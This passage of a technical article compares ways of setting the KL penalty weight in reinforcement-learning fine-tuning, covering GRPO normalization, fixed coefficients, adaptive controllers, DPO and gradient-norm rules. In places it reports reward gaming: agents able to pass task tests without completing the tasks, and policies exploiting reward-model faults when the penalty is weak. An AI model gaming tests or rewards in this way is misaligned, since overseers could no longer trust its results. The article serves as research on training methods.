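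In the two-answer example, let B be correct and A incorrect, so the reference has a pass rate of 0.2. With the original rewards and β = 1, the best policy chooses B 40% of the time. If we divide the rewards by their standard deviation and subtract the exact KL divergence, a policy that improves steadily from the reference settles at choosing B about 68% of the time. The effective weight on the KL divergence is then 0.47.

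At β = 0.5, the policy settles at 65% correct answers with the original rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation leaves no stopping point short of 100%. As p approaches 1, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, so the reward's pull grows faster than the penalty's. The finite size of real groups limits this effect, because when every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and only the penalty acts.

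Yao and colleagues see the division as part of the objective. They show that with 0/1 rewards, it makes GRPO maximize 2 arcsin √p for each prompt instead of the pass rate p. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. On this reading, β is still a constant exchange rate, but in units of the transformed pass rate. This weighting is a coherent preference about which prompts to improve, but it does not depend on how good the reference is.

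Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much the policy diverges on each prompt. In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) approximate the divergence of the starting policy from the best policy. With the original 0/1 rewards, the leading term is p(1−p)/(2β²), which is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01. After the division, it is 1/(2β²) for every prompt, so GRPO seems to fix the amount of KL divergence per prompt instead of the rate at which reward is traded against it.

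That approximation holds only when β is large. At β = 0.05 it gives 200 nats for every prompt, while the exact figures are about 19 nats at p = 0.5 and 194 at p = 0.01. At the values of β that developers use, both the exchange rate and the budget vary across prompts.

### KL inside the normalized reward

Moving the penalty into the reward before the division seems like an easy fix, because GRPO would then divide both terms by the same number and the ratio between them would be β for every prompt.

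The trouble is that the standard deviation now depends on the penalty too. Write D for the sum of the log-ratios over a response. Yao and colleagues give the variance of the combined reward as

p(1−p) − 2β · Cov(r, D) + β² · Var(D)

If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, only the last term remains, and the standard deviation is β times the standard deviation of D. Dividing the penalty by this standard deviation cancels β, so for such a group β = 0.0001 and β = 1 give identical updates, which push the policy towards the reference at full strength. Yao and colleagues used groups of five, and at a pass rate of 1%, about 95% of groups that size contain no correct answer.

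The experiment involved training three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With the penalty inside the normalized reward, training collapsed on all three. GRPO with no penalty, or with the penalty in the loss, improved on the base model each time. The paper attributes the collapse to the penalty distorting the 2 arcsin √p objective. The cancellation of β may also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

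Their alternative is to normalize only the reward and then subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from each token to the end of the response. With β = 0.01, this method beat the other versions on all six benchmarks for the largest model, but its results on the two smaller models were mixed. The method restores the pressure on early tokens, but the effective weight still varies with the pass rate, as in ordinary GRPO.

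### Removing the normalization

Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that plans a car's path. It first trained the model to predict human driving, then used GRPO with rules that reward safety, comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit. The reference was the model from the first stage, which was not fully trustworthy because more than 10% of the training scenes contained speeding.

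In nearly 80% of groups, none of the sampled paths broke a safety rule, so the rewards differed only in minor matters such as comfort. Rewards in groups with a collision had a much larger spread. Dividing by the standard deviation removed this difference in spread. As a result, the effective weight of the pull towards the reference, relative to the original reward, was highest in the groups with collisions, where the planner most needed to change. Ordinary GRPO improved the overall driving score but lowered the collision-avoidance score from 94.8 to 93.9.

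The rewards in *Plan-R1* lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. Tang and colleagues explain that developers tune β with this implicit scaling in place. If the division is removed and β stays the same, the reward term shrinks, the penalty dominates, and the policy stops improving.

They therefore divided every group's centred rewards by the same constant, c = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the effective weight on the original reward is 0.01 for every scene. The collision-avoidance score rose to 97.3.

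They also tried other values of β. Lower values let the planner drift too far from the reference, which hurt generalization and stability, while higher values kept it from becoming safer. But performance was stable for any c between 0.0001 and 0.1. This is odd, because the effective weight is the product of β and c, so a tenfold cut in either should change the balance equally. The choice of β may have mattered less than the first set of runs suggests, or the overall size of the updates may have affected the results.

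### Values in use

Small constants are common in open recipes, but they multiply different things.

| Source | Task | β | How the penalty enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REBEL* (2024) | Summarization | 0.05 | Subtracted from the reward model's score, over the whole response |
| Lambert, on open-instruct | General training library | 0.05 | Added to the loss |
| Kaddour | Reversing short sequences | 0.04 | Added to the loss, after GRPO's division |
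| Yao and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.01 | Subtracted from the normalized advantage, over the remaining tokens |
| Tang and colleagues | Driving | 0.1 | Added to the loss, with centred rewards divided by 0.1 |

In the original reward units, the driving weight is 0.01. The mathematics weight varies with the pass rate and is at most 0.005, but it applies to sums over texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The table therefore doesn't show that the driving researchers trusted their reference ten times as much as the mathematics researchers trusted theirs.

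### Recipes with no penalty

In 2026, the GLM-5 recipe for agents, which use tools over many steps, dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" (quoted in Lambert). The Kimi recipes go further and keep no reference policy.

In TMax, the recipe for terminal agents mentioned earlier, a small penalty reduced collapse but lowered the reward. Lambert, one of its developers, gives no figures for this trade-off. The paper, *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), lists β = 0 among its settings but reports no comparison of runs with and without a penalty. Lambert's claim may well be right, but readers can't tell how much the penalty lowered the reward or improved stability.

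Ivison and colleagues' runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. They addressed this by other means, calculating the model's output layer at higher numerical precision, sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, and making the software that runs the agents' commands more reliable. With better infrastructure alone, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000.

These recipes still limit how far the policy can move, but they do so without a prior. When tasks are long or generation and training run in separate programs, the model that wrote a response can differ slightly from the model that learns from it. TMax ignores tokens for which the two models' probabilities differ too much. Lambert describes this drift, rather than drift from the starting model, as the main source of failure in long agent runs.

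The length of the responses may be another reason to drop the penalty. TMax allows up to 65,536 tokens per response. At 0.01 nats per token, a response that long would have a divergence of about 655 nats. With β = 0.05, the summed penalty would be about 33, compared with a reward of 1 for success. A β that suits short answers would be far too strong for responses this long.

Lambert argues for a smaller penalty because developers can trust rewards based on automatic checks more than learned reward models. That is at least an argument about trust, but the checks also need to be verified. Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their 14,601 tasks, and it judged that an agent could pass the tests for 76% of them without fully completing the task. Repairing or removing the faulty tasks raised the trained model's score on a standard terminal benchmark from 27.3% to 29.6%.

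Dropping the penalty did not damage the model's other abilities in the reported tests. Its score on a mathematics competition, taken with access to a terminal, rose from 72% to 93%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an earlier study of learned reward models, also turned the penalty off for most of its runs and found that the penalty's effect resembled stopping training early.

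### A collapse without the penalty

An experiment by Kaddour seems to suggest the opposite. A small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, learned to reverse sequences of two symbols. It made eight attempts at each prompt, and an attempt earned a reward only if the whole answer was correct. The percentages are the share of answers with at least one mistake.

| Sequence length | GRPO with β = 0.04 | GRPO with β = 0 |
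|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | Over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | Over 95% |

Without the penalty, the error rose during training. But the model started from scratch, so there was no earlier model to use as a prior. The penalty instead pulled towards the policy that had generated the current batch of answers, and that policy changed with every batch.

Kaddour reused each batch for several updates, and the penalty kept the policy from moving too far from the data during them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for limiting the size of each policy change when rewards are rare, but it is not evidence about how much to trust a pretrained model. It is consistent with the agent recipes, which also limit the gap between the policy that generates the data and the policy trained on it.

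### When a fixed weight goes wrong

Copying a value from another setup is the most obvious way to get the weight wrong. An engineer who uses β = 0.05 from a GRPO recipe in TMax would get a much stronger penalty than expected, because TMax subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a prompt with a 1% pass rate, the effective weight would be 0.05 instead of 0.005 as in GRPO. The right value can also change a lot within one paper. Kaddour used 0.04 for the small transformer and 0.001 for a language model solving school mathematics problems.

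A value that works for one model may also fail for another on the same task. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to the loss helped the 4-billion-parameter model on all six benchmarks. On one set of competition problems, the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 29% to 47%. The same kind of penalty hurt the 30-billion-parameter model on all six benchmarks.

A fixed β also doesn't determine how far the policy moves, since real runs rarely reach the best policy for that β. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end at different divergences. If one scores higher, a researcher can't easily tell whether it learned better or just moved further. Lambert gives this as a reason for the early practice of adjusting β during training.

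A β that is too high stalls learning, and one that is too low allows drift, as in the driving experiments. Stalled learning shows up in the training reward, but drift may not, since the reward can keep rising while the policy loses abilities that the reward does not measure.

### The case for a tuned constant

A fixed coefficient is still a reasonable choice. It is a single number that anyone can read in a configuration file and reuse in another run. It doesn't react to noise during training, so a changing weight can't be the cause if a run goes wrong.

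The strongest argument for a fixed coefficient is that developers can choose it by results. Tang and colleagues tried several values of β, tested the planners in simulated traffic and kept the value whose planner drove best. They didn't need to know the reward's units or the reference's error rate, because both already affected the driving scores. A weight chosen this way can reflect how much the reference deserves trust, even if nobody has quantified that trust.

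However, the test has to measure something other than the training reward. If the same faulty reward model is used for both training and testing, a β that lets the policy exploit the model's faults will score higher. The driving tests were better because they scored the outcome of 15 seconds of simulated traffic, although they checked many of the same things as the reward.

Standardizing scores can make a fixed coefficient easier to choose. Kaddour's method uses standardized scores with a fixed weight on the divergence from the policy that generated the data. In one sequence task, every weight from 0.25 to 2 reached 1% error within 141 steps, and only a weight of 4 was much slower, at 260 steps. A developer would not need an exact value within that eightfold range. But the task was small and had no pretrained reference, so the result is weak evidence about anchoring a large model to a prior.

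A tuned value of β is valid only for the setup it was tuned on, so a new reward, a longer response limit or a different normalization requires another search. Ivison and colleagues typically used eight machines with H100 processors for two to three days per run, so trying five values of β would occupy those machines for 10 to 15 days. A team without that much compute will probably copy a value from someone else's recipe.

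## Controllers that hold the KL divergence at a target

With a fixed β, the final divergence depends on the reward's scale, the random seed and the length of the run. With a controller, the developer instead chooses a target divergence, and the program measures the actual divergence during training and adjusts β to bring it to the target.

### Doubling and halving β

An early version appears in Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They argued that a single β rarely suits different problems, or even one problem from start to finish. After each policy update, their rule halves β if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, doubles it if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target, and otherwise leaves it alone. With a target of 0.01 nats, β stays put between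 0.0067 and 0.015:

| Measured divergence | β before | β after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.016 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.012 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 2 |

The starting value hardly matters, because the rule quickly corrects it. Schulman and colleagues compared the rule with fixed penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The rule scored 0.74 with the best of three targets, and the fixed penalty scored 0.72 with the best of four values, which is a small gap for 21 runs per setting. Clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio, scored 0.82.

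The reference in this rule is the policy from just before the update, so the target limits the size of each step but not how far the policy can move over a long run. *Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling* (2026) uses a controller for the same purpose. It schedules electricity use on dairy farms, where changing tariffs alter the size of the rewards, and reports smoother convergence with an adjustable penalty. Neither controller is based on trust in a pretrained model.

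### The 2019 controller

Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to the divergence from the original language model. To make runs with different random seeds end at comparable divergences, they adjusted β in some experiments with

e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Here are five updates with a target of 8 nats, starting from β = 0.1:

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | After clipping | New β |
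|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.2 | 0.0980 |
| 7.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0970 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.0970 |
| 8.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0980 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1000 |

No update can change β by more than 2%, so a single outlying measurement does little harm. The limit also makes β slow to adjust. Doubling it takes at least 35 updates, and increasing it tenfold takes at least 117. The runs were long enough for this, since two million episodes in batches of 1,024 allow about 1,950 updates if β changes once per batch.

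The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, in continuations of 24 tokens. The summarization experiments used a fixed β again. The samples also help to separate two of the penalty's purposes, keeping outputs varied and keeping them coherent. Without a penalty, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced gibberish, so encouraging variety was not enough to keep the text coherent.

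Separately, Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward model. This mattered when they collected human labels during training, because they then retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from a new random output layer, and each version could have had a different scale. A controller would eventually have corrected for a change in scale, but with a fixed β, only normalization would have done so.

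Other projects adopted the controller with small changes. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.1 and measured the divergence per token. *PowerGenie* (2026), which designs power converters, multiplies β by an exponential of the error and keeps β within bounds. PyTorch includes the 2019 version as a class, *AdaptiveKLController*, but Lambert notes that the developers of the TRL training library deleted their version in a rewrite.

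### The target as a budget and β as its price

A controller approximately solves a constrained problem: maximize the expected reward, subject to a KL divergence of at most K. The standard method, due to Lagrange, subtracts a multiplier times the excess:

expected reward − β · (KL − K)

Since βK does not depend on the policy, this is the usual KL-penalized objective. The right β is the one whose best policy uses exactly K nats, and it equals the extra reward that policy could earn with one more nat. With a controller, a developer chooses the divergence and lets β adjust, instead of fixing β and accepting whatever divergence results.

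The KL coefficient scales with the reward's units. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) makes this point about a similar multiplier on a safety constraint.

Developers can also search for a suitable β by hand. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) chose β so that the resulting divergence preserved the model's helpfulness and kept the randomness of its outputs roughly constant. Below a threshold, larger divergences produced policies that stayed safer after later fine-tuning. This gives developers a reason, based on tests of the finished model, to choose a particular target.

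A developer who mainly fears that training will erase a model's earlier abilities has good reason to set a limit on KL divergence in nats. Lambert cites a study in which such forgetting closely followed the model's divergence from the original model (R² = 0.96). A limit on divergence therefore addresses forgetting more directly than a penalty coefficient, whose effect changes with the reward's units. However, the study measured KL(original ‖ policy), whereas the controllers for language models use KL(policy ‖ original).

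### A normally distributed reward

A simple case gives the price as a formula. Suppose that the rewards of the reference's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), so the density of rewards under it is proportional to

exp( −(r − m)²/(2σ²) + r/β )

Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation and a mean of m + σ²/β. The ratio between the two policies' probabilities depends on a response only through its reward, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between the two reward distributions. For normal distributions with equal standard deviations, that is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ²:

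KL = (σ²/β)² / (2σ²) = σ²/(2β²)

Setting this equal to the budget K gives

β = σ/√(2K)

The mean reward rises by σ²/β, which equals σ√(2K). The derivative of this gain with respect to K is σ/√(2K), which equals β, as it should, because at the optimum the marginal reward equals the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

| Budget (nats) | β if σ = 1 | β if σ = 10 | Rise in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
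| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2σ |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4σ |
| 32 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 8σ |

With a KL target of 8 nats, β is 0.25 for a reward with a standard deviation of 1 and 2.5 for the same reward multiplied by 10. The policy is the same in both cases, so the controller adjusts for the reward's scale, as long as training lasts long enough for β to settle.

The formula also shows how large a KL divergence a fixed β can allow. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. With σ = 1, the best policies would be 50 and 556 nats from the reference. Their policies probably stopped well short of that, since training was finite and real rewards do not stay normally distributed so far from the mean.

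A single β also divides the budget unevenly among prompts. Suppose σ is 0.5 for half the prompts and 2 for the rest. An average of 8 nats then requires β = 0.36, which gives 0.9 nats to each prompt in the first half and 15.1 to each in the second. This division makes sense if a large σ means some answers really are much better than others. But if σ is large because of errors in the reward model, most of the budget goes to the prompts with the worst errors.

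Sometimes σ is not known in advance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards a student model for following the changes that reinforcement learning made to a teacher. The scale of this reward depends on the teacher's own reward and β, and neither can be recovered from the teacher's checkpoints. A KL target would remove the need to know σ, but the method doesn't use one. It adjusts the student's coefficient according to the sign of the average reward.

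### What a target assumes about trust

In the running example, the anchoring term ½μ² equals the KL divergence of a normal distribution centred on μ from one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, so a controller can hold it at a target. A target of 1.125 nats gives an estimate of 1.5, which is the Bayesian answer for the original four measurements. In the table, the target stays the same and the rest of the problem changes.

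| Situation | λ after the controller settles | Controller's estimate | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Task loss multiplied by 10 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 400 measurements averaging 3 | 400 | 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Noise standard deviation of 4 instead of 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Four measurements averaging 9 | 20 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Four measurements averaging 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

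The controller handles the change of units correctly, but it does not respond to the extra measurements or the noisier instrument because neither changes the KL divergence it holds constant. It does worse in the last row, where the data alone put μ at 1. That uses only 0.5 nats, so the controller keeps lowering λ without ever reaching the target of 1.125. The prior loses all its influence, even though the data lie closer to it here than in any other row.

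Any judgement of trust must therefore be built into the KL budget, and the controller cannot check that judgement. Suppose two rewards both have σ = 1, but the first has a correlation of 0.9 with the developer's real goal and the second has none. With a budget of 8 nats, the controller sets β = 0.25 for both, and both measured rewards rise by 4 standard deviations. If the rewards and the goal are jointly normal, the goal improves by 3.6 of its own standard deviations with the first reward and does not improve with the second. The right budget for a flawed reward depends on the reward's errors, which the measured divergence does not show.

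A controller with a target of 8 nats would allow the same divergence if the reward had the wrong sign. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. It soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, which the labellers had been told to rate very low. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A KL target would not have helped, because it controls the size of the change and the fault was in the direction.

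The weight can also vanish in language model training, as it does in the last row of the table. If a reward model gives every response the same score, nothing pushes the policy away from the reference, so the divergence stays near zero and the 2019 controller cuts β by 2% at every update. After 1,000 updates, β has fallen from 0.25 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a retrained reward model then started to distinguish between responses, there would be almost no penalty on the policy, and β would need about 1,020 updates to recover, even at the controller's maximum rate. A lower bound on β prevents this, but while β stays at the bound, it acts as a fixed coefficient.

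Even a sensible KL target for one model may not suit another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that KL-penalized training of the language model Pythia 6.9B was stable and effective with only a small KL divergence, and concludes that the suitable amount of divergence depends on the model. A controller with a larger target, perhaps copied from another model, would have lowered β until the divergence rose to that target.

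### Lag and oscillation

In Ziegler and colleagues' controller, β accumulates the effect of all past errors. Engineers call this integral control, and it tends to overshoot. Ziegler and colleagues call the controller proportional because each change in β is proportional to the current error.

Suppose that σ = 1 and β starts at 0.25, the right value for a target of 8 nats. The policy needs time to learn, so its divergence takes 80 updates to reach 6.4 nats. Until then the error is at its lower limit, and β falls by 2% with each update, ending at 0.05. The best policy at β = 0.05 is about 200 nats from the reference, and the policy now moves towards it. β starts to rise only after the divergence has passed the target, and then needs another 82 updates at the maximum rate to return to 0.25.

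Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern with safety costs. Costs and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Their remedy was PID control, a standard engineering method with three terms:

multiplier = K_P · excess + K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)

The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds its limit, and falls to zero when the excess is gone. The integral term adjusts the multiplier until the cost stays at the limit. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues set negative values of the multiplier to zero and smoothed the noisy measurements.

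In simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the proportional term damped the oscillations. Raising K_I alone also removed them, but the penalty then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the derivative term prevented overshoot in an environment where the other versions exceeded the limit.

*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID control and the plain multiplier after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both had an average reward of 2.91. PID control had a lower mean safety cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher cost at the 99th percentile (83 against 64). The paper promotes a rival method and used a different base algorithm, so it does not refute the earlier result, but PID control evidently needs testing on each new task.

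The right controller settings can also depend on the units of the reward. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 10, training behaved as if they had divided all the controller's gains by 10. Their formula computes the multiplier by addition, so a gain that suits small rewards is too weak for large ones. The 2019 controller avoids this problem because it changes β by a percentage, but it still needs time to reach a distant value.

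*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, combines percentage changes with PID control. It aims for 0.15 nats per token, the middle of a range from 0.10 to 0.20. Its other safeguards are:

- β stays between 0.001 and 100.
- The sum of past errors stays between −5 and 5, so a long period below the target cannot build up an unlimited correction.
- A moving average smooths the measured divergence.
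- The derivative term is off for the first 100 steps.

The developers chose gains that, in their checks, brought the KL divergence into the target range in under 200 steps and overshot by less than 10%. They had to choose three gains and several limits to replace one coefficient, and they advise retuning the gains for models of other sizes.

A controller can also have the wrong sign. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) describes a rule that reduces the KL weight when the divergence is far above the target and increases it when the divergence is far below, which would drive the divergence away from the target. The description may be mistaken, since the stated aim is to stay close to the target.

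### Measuring the divergence

The sampled estimate of the divergence is noisy. In the normal example at 8 nats, the log-ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of σ/β, or 4 nats. Averaging over 1,024 responses gives a standard error of 0.125 nats, which is too small to matter. With 16 responses the standard error is 1 nat, an eighth of the target, so the controller partly adjusts β in response to sampling noise.

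Smoothing reduces the noise but adds lag. A dead band, a range around the target in which β does not change, avoids needless corrections. PPO's rule has a wide one. Noise is a smaller problem for classifiers, because a program can sum the divergence over all the classes. *ClaHF* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller with bounds on β for text classification, on datasets with only a few classes.

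Even with an accurate measurement, a controller can't hold the KL divergence at its target if β has no effect on the policy. One easy way to cause this is to code the penalty as the average of the sampled log-ratios and let the software differentiate it. For each sample this gives the gradient of the policy's log-probability, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and found that this kind of estimate enforced no KL regularization at any β. A controller would keep raising β as the divergence grew, which would only add noise.

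A target's strictness also depends on response length, because divergence adds up over tokens, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for sentiment, which came to 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, the same total would allow only 0.01 nats per token. A policy that learned to write longer answers would therefore face a rising β even if its behaviour at each token stayed the same.

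A per-token target has the opposite drawback. At 0.15 nats per token, a 24-token response may use 3.6 nats and a 1,000-token response may use 150. The policy can also lower its average divergence by padding a response with words that the reference model would have written anyway. A developer has to decide whether long answers should be allowed more total divergence than short ones, since the controller will enforce either choice.

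### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each data point, such as an image, into a short code and reconstructs it from the code. The encoder produces a probability distribution over codes. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the KL divergence of that distribution from a fixed prior, usually a standard normal.

When a VAE's reconstruction term is a log-likelihood, a weight of 1 on the KL divergence makes the objective a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. Developers often use other weights because VAEs can ignore their latent codes or produce blurred images.

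*ControlVAE* (Shao, Yao and colleagues, 2020) holds the KL divergence at a target by adjusting β with a proportional and an integral term. It omits the derivative term, which amplifies noise, and freezes the integral term whenever β leaves its permitted range. On images of faces, a target of 170 nats matched the ordinary VAE's divergence, and β settled at 1. Raising the target to 200 nats improved a standard measure of image quality from 58.7 to 55.2 (lower is better). To separate the factors behind simple shapes, such as size and position, *ControlVAE* raised the target gradually to 18 nats. β began high and fell to about 1.8, and reconstruction was better than with a fixed β of 100.

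Shao and colleagues say that the choice of target depends largely on the application, and that when generating text or images, a higher target suits variety and a lower one suits accuracy. The prior was a standard normal distribution throughout, so the targets differ because the developers wanted different things from the codes, not because they trusted the prior more or less.

*Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) limits the reconstruction error instead of the KL divergence. Its algorithm, GECO, minimizes the divergence subject to that limit. The multiplier applies to the error and corresponds to 1/β. GECO raises it while the error is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. Rezende and Viola argue that people can choose an acceptable error more easily than a target divergence in nats, because they can look at the reconstructed images.

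On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior was 725 nats with the ordinary objective and 45 with GECO, at an acceptable reconstruction error. With the ordinary objective, part of the divergence came from encoding details that no viewer would notice.

In the running example, a GECO-style limit on the task loss can be set from the known noise. Four measurements with a noise standard deviation of 2 have an expected task loss of 8 at the true mean. The smallest μ that keeps the task loss at or below 8 is 2, which corresponds to a λ of 2. Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 1.5 and a λ of 4. Unlike a KL target, the limit depends on how reliable the data are, but it still doesn't depend on the width of the prior.

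*Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* (2019) raises the further objection that GECO's objective is guaranteed to be the usual lower bound only when its multiplier equals 1, or a scaled lower bound when the multiplier is smaller, and has no such guarantee at larger values. The developer gets the chosen image quality but may lose the probabilistic meaning of the weight.

### DualLoop-DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it computes a margin M, the log-ratio of the policy to the reference for the preferred response minus the log-ratio for the rejected one. It then minimizes

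−ln s(βM), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

In theory, this leads to the same reward-tilted optimum as a KL penalty. In training, however, β acts differently, because there is no separate KL term for it to multiply. The strength with which a pair pushes the margin up is β · s(−βM):

| Margin M | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The larger β pushes the policy away from the reference twice as hard at the start and holds it back only once the margin exceeds about 9 nats. Raising β therefore restrains a policy late in training but can make it move away from the reference faster early on.

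Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, adjusts β with two loops. The fast loop multiplies it by 1 + 4H, where H measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch, so that ambiguous pairs have more effect. The slow loop multiplies the base value of β by

exp( 0.01 · (smoothed KL − 0.04) / 0.04 )

A smoothed divergence of 0.08, twice the target, therefore raises the base value by 1% per step. The base starts at 0.1, stays between 0.05 and 2, and doesn't change while the smoothed divergence is inside a 10% dead band around the target.

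The slow loop works only if a larger β reduces drift. Yet Chai also attributes "excessive drift from the reference policy" to high β, which fits early training. The experiment lasted only 120 steps, with about 300 preference pairs and one random seed, so many margins may have stayed in the range where raising β pushes the policy harder. If so, the slow loop would increase drift when it raised β to reduce it.

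The reported results are nevertheless strong. Two language models judged answers to 200 prompts and preferred DualLoop-DPO to a fixed β in 86% of comparisons. This fell to 78% without the smoothing and to 80% without the fast loop. Chai does not report a run without the slow loop, so the contribution of the KL target is unknown.

For the baseline, Chai tried fixed β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the largest did best, so an even larger one might have done better. The fast loop can only raise β above its base, so some of the gain may come from a higher average β. In addition, the fixed β of 0.2 beat the original model in 92% of comparisons according to one judge and 84% according to the other, on 50 prompts, while DualLoop-DPO beat it in 87%. These similar results make it hard to explain why the two methods differed so much when compared directly. The judges also disagreed about the gains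 over two other methods that adjust β, with one preferring DualLoop-DPO about 91% of the time and the other about 64%.

On a set of safety prompts, DualLoop-DPO beat the fixed-β model in 83% of comparisons but beat the original reference model in only 31%. The reference model usually gave the better answer on these prompts, and training with a KL target of 0.04 did not preserve that advantage.

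## Matching gradient norms

The rules in this section measure the current gradient norm of each term in the objective, whereas a KL controller measures how far the model has moved. The gradient norm is the length of a term's gradient vector, and it shows how strongly that term affects the parameters. The rules choose weights that bring these norms to a set ratio. Engineers developed them to combine losses in different units, such as errors in metres and errors in class labels, not to express belief in a prior.

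### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), in *GradNorm*, considered a network that makes several predictions about an image, such as the distance to each point and the direction each surface faces. If one task's loss produces much larger gradients than the others, it dominates the training of the layers they share. GradNorm gives each task i a weight wᵢ, starting at 1, and repeats these steps throughout training:

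1. Compute the gradient norm Gᵢ of each weighted loss, usually on the last shared layer only.
2. Average these norms to get Ḡ.
3. Divide each task's current loss by its initial loss, then divide the result by its average over the tasks. This gives rᵢ, which is above 1 for tasks that have improved less than average.
4. Set a target norm of Ḡ · rᵢ^α for each task.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink the gaps between the norms and their targets. The program holds the targets constant in this step, because the weights could otherwise drift towards zero.
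6. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks, which stops them from changing the overall learning rate.

Suppose two tasks have gradient norms of 10 and 2, and their losses have fallen to 40% and 80% of their initial values. The average norm is 6, and r is 0.67 for the first task and 1.33 for the second. With α = 0, both targets are 6. With α = 1, they are 4 and 8, so the slower task gets the larger gradient. If nothing else changed, the weights would then settle at about 0.18 and 1.82.

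This makes sense when every loss should fall, but a prior-anchoring term usually rises as the model learns from the data, and GradNorm treats that rise as a lack of progress. In the running example, moving μ from 1 to 2 cuts the task loss from 14 to 8 and raises the anchoring term from 0.5 to 2. With α = 1, the anchoring term's target norm would be seven times that of the task loss. If training starts at the reference, the anchoring term's initial value is zero and step 3 divides by zero.

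### A simpler ratio

With only two terms, a program can set the weight directly:

λ = ρ · ‖∇L‖ / ‖∇A‖

The developer chooses ρ, the length of the weighted second gradient as a fraction of the first gradient's length. The program recomputes λ at every step and treats it as a constant when differentiating the objective.

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used this rule with ρ = 1 to train VQGAN, which compresses images into codes and reconstructs them. L is the reconstruction loss, and an adversarial loss takes the place of A. The adversarial loss comes from a second network that tries to tell reconstructions from real images. Esser and colleagues measured both gradient norms at the decoder's last layer and added 10⁻⁶ to the denominator. They also recommended keeping the adversarial loss's weight at zero for at least the first pass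 through the data, since longer warm-ups generally led to better reconstructions.

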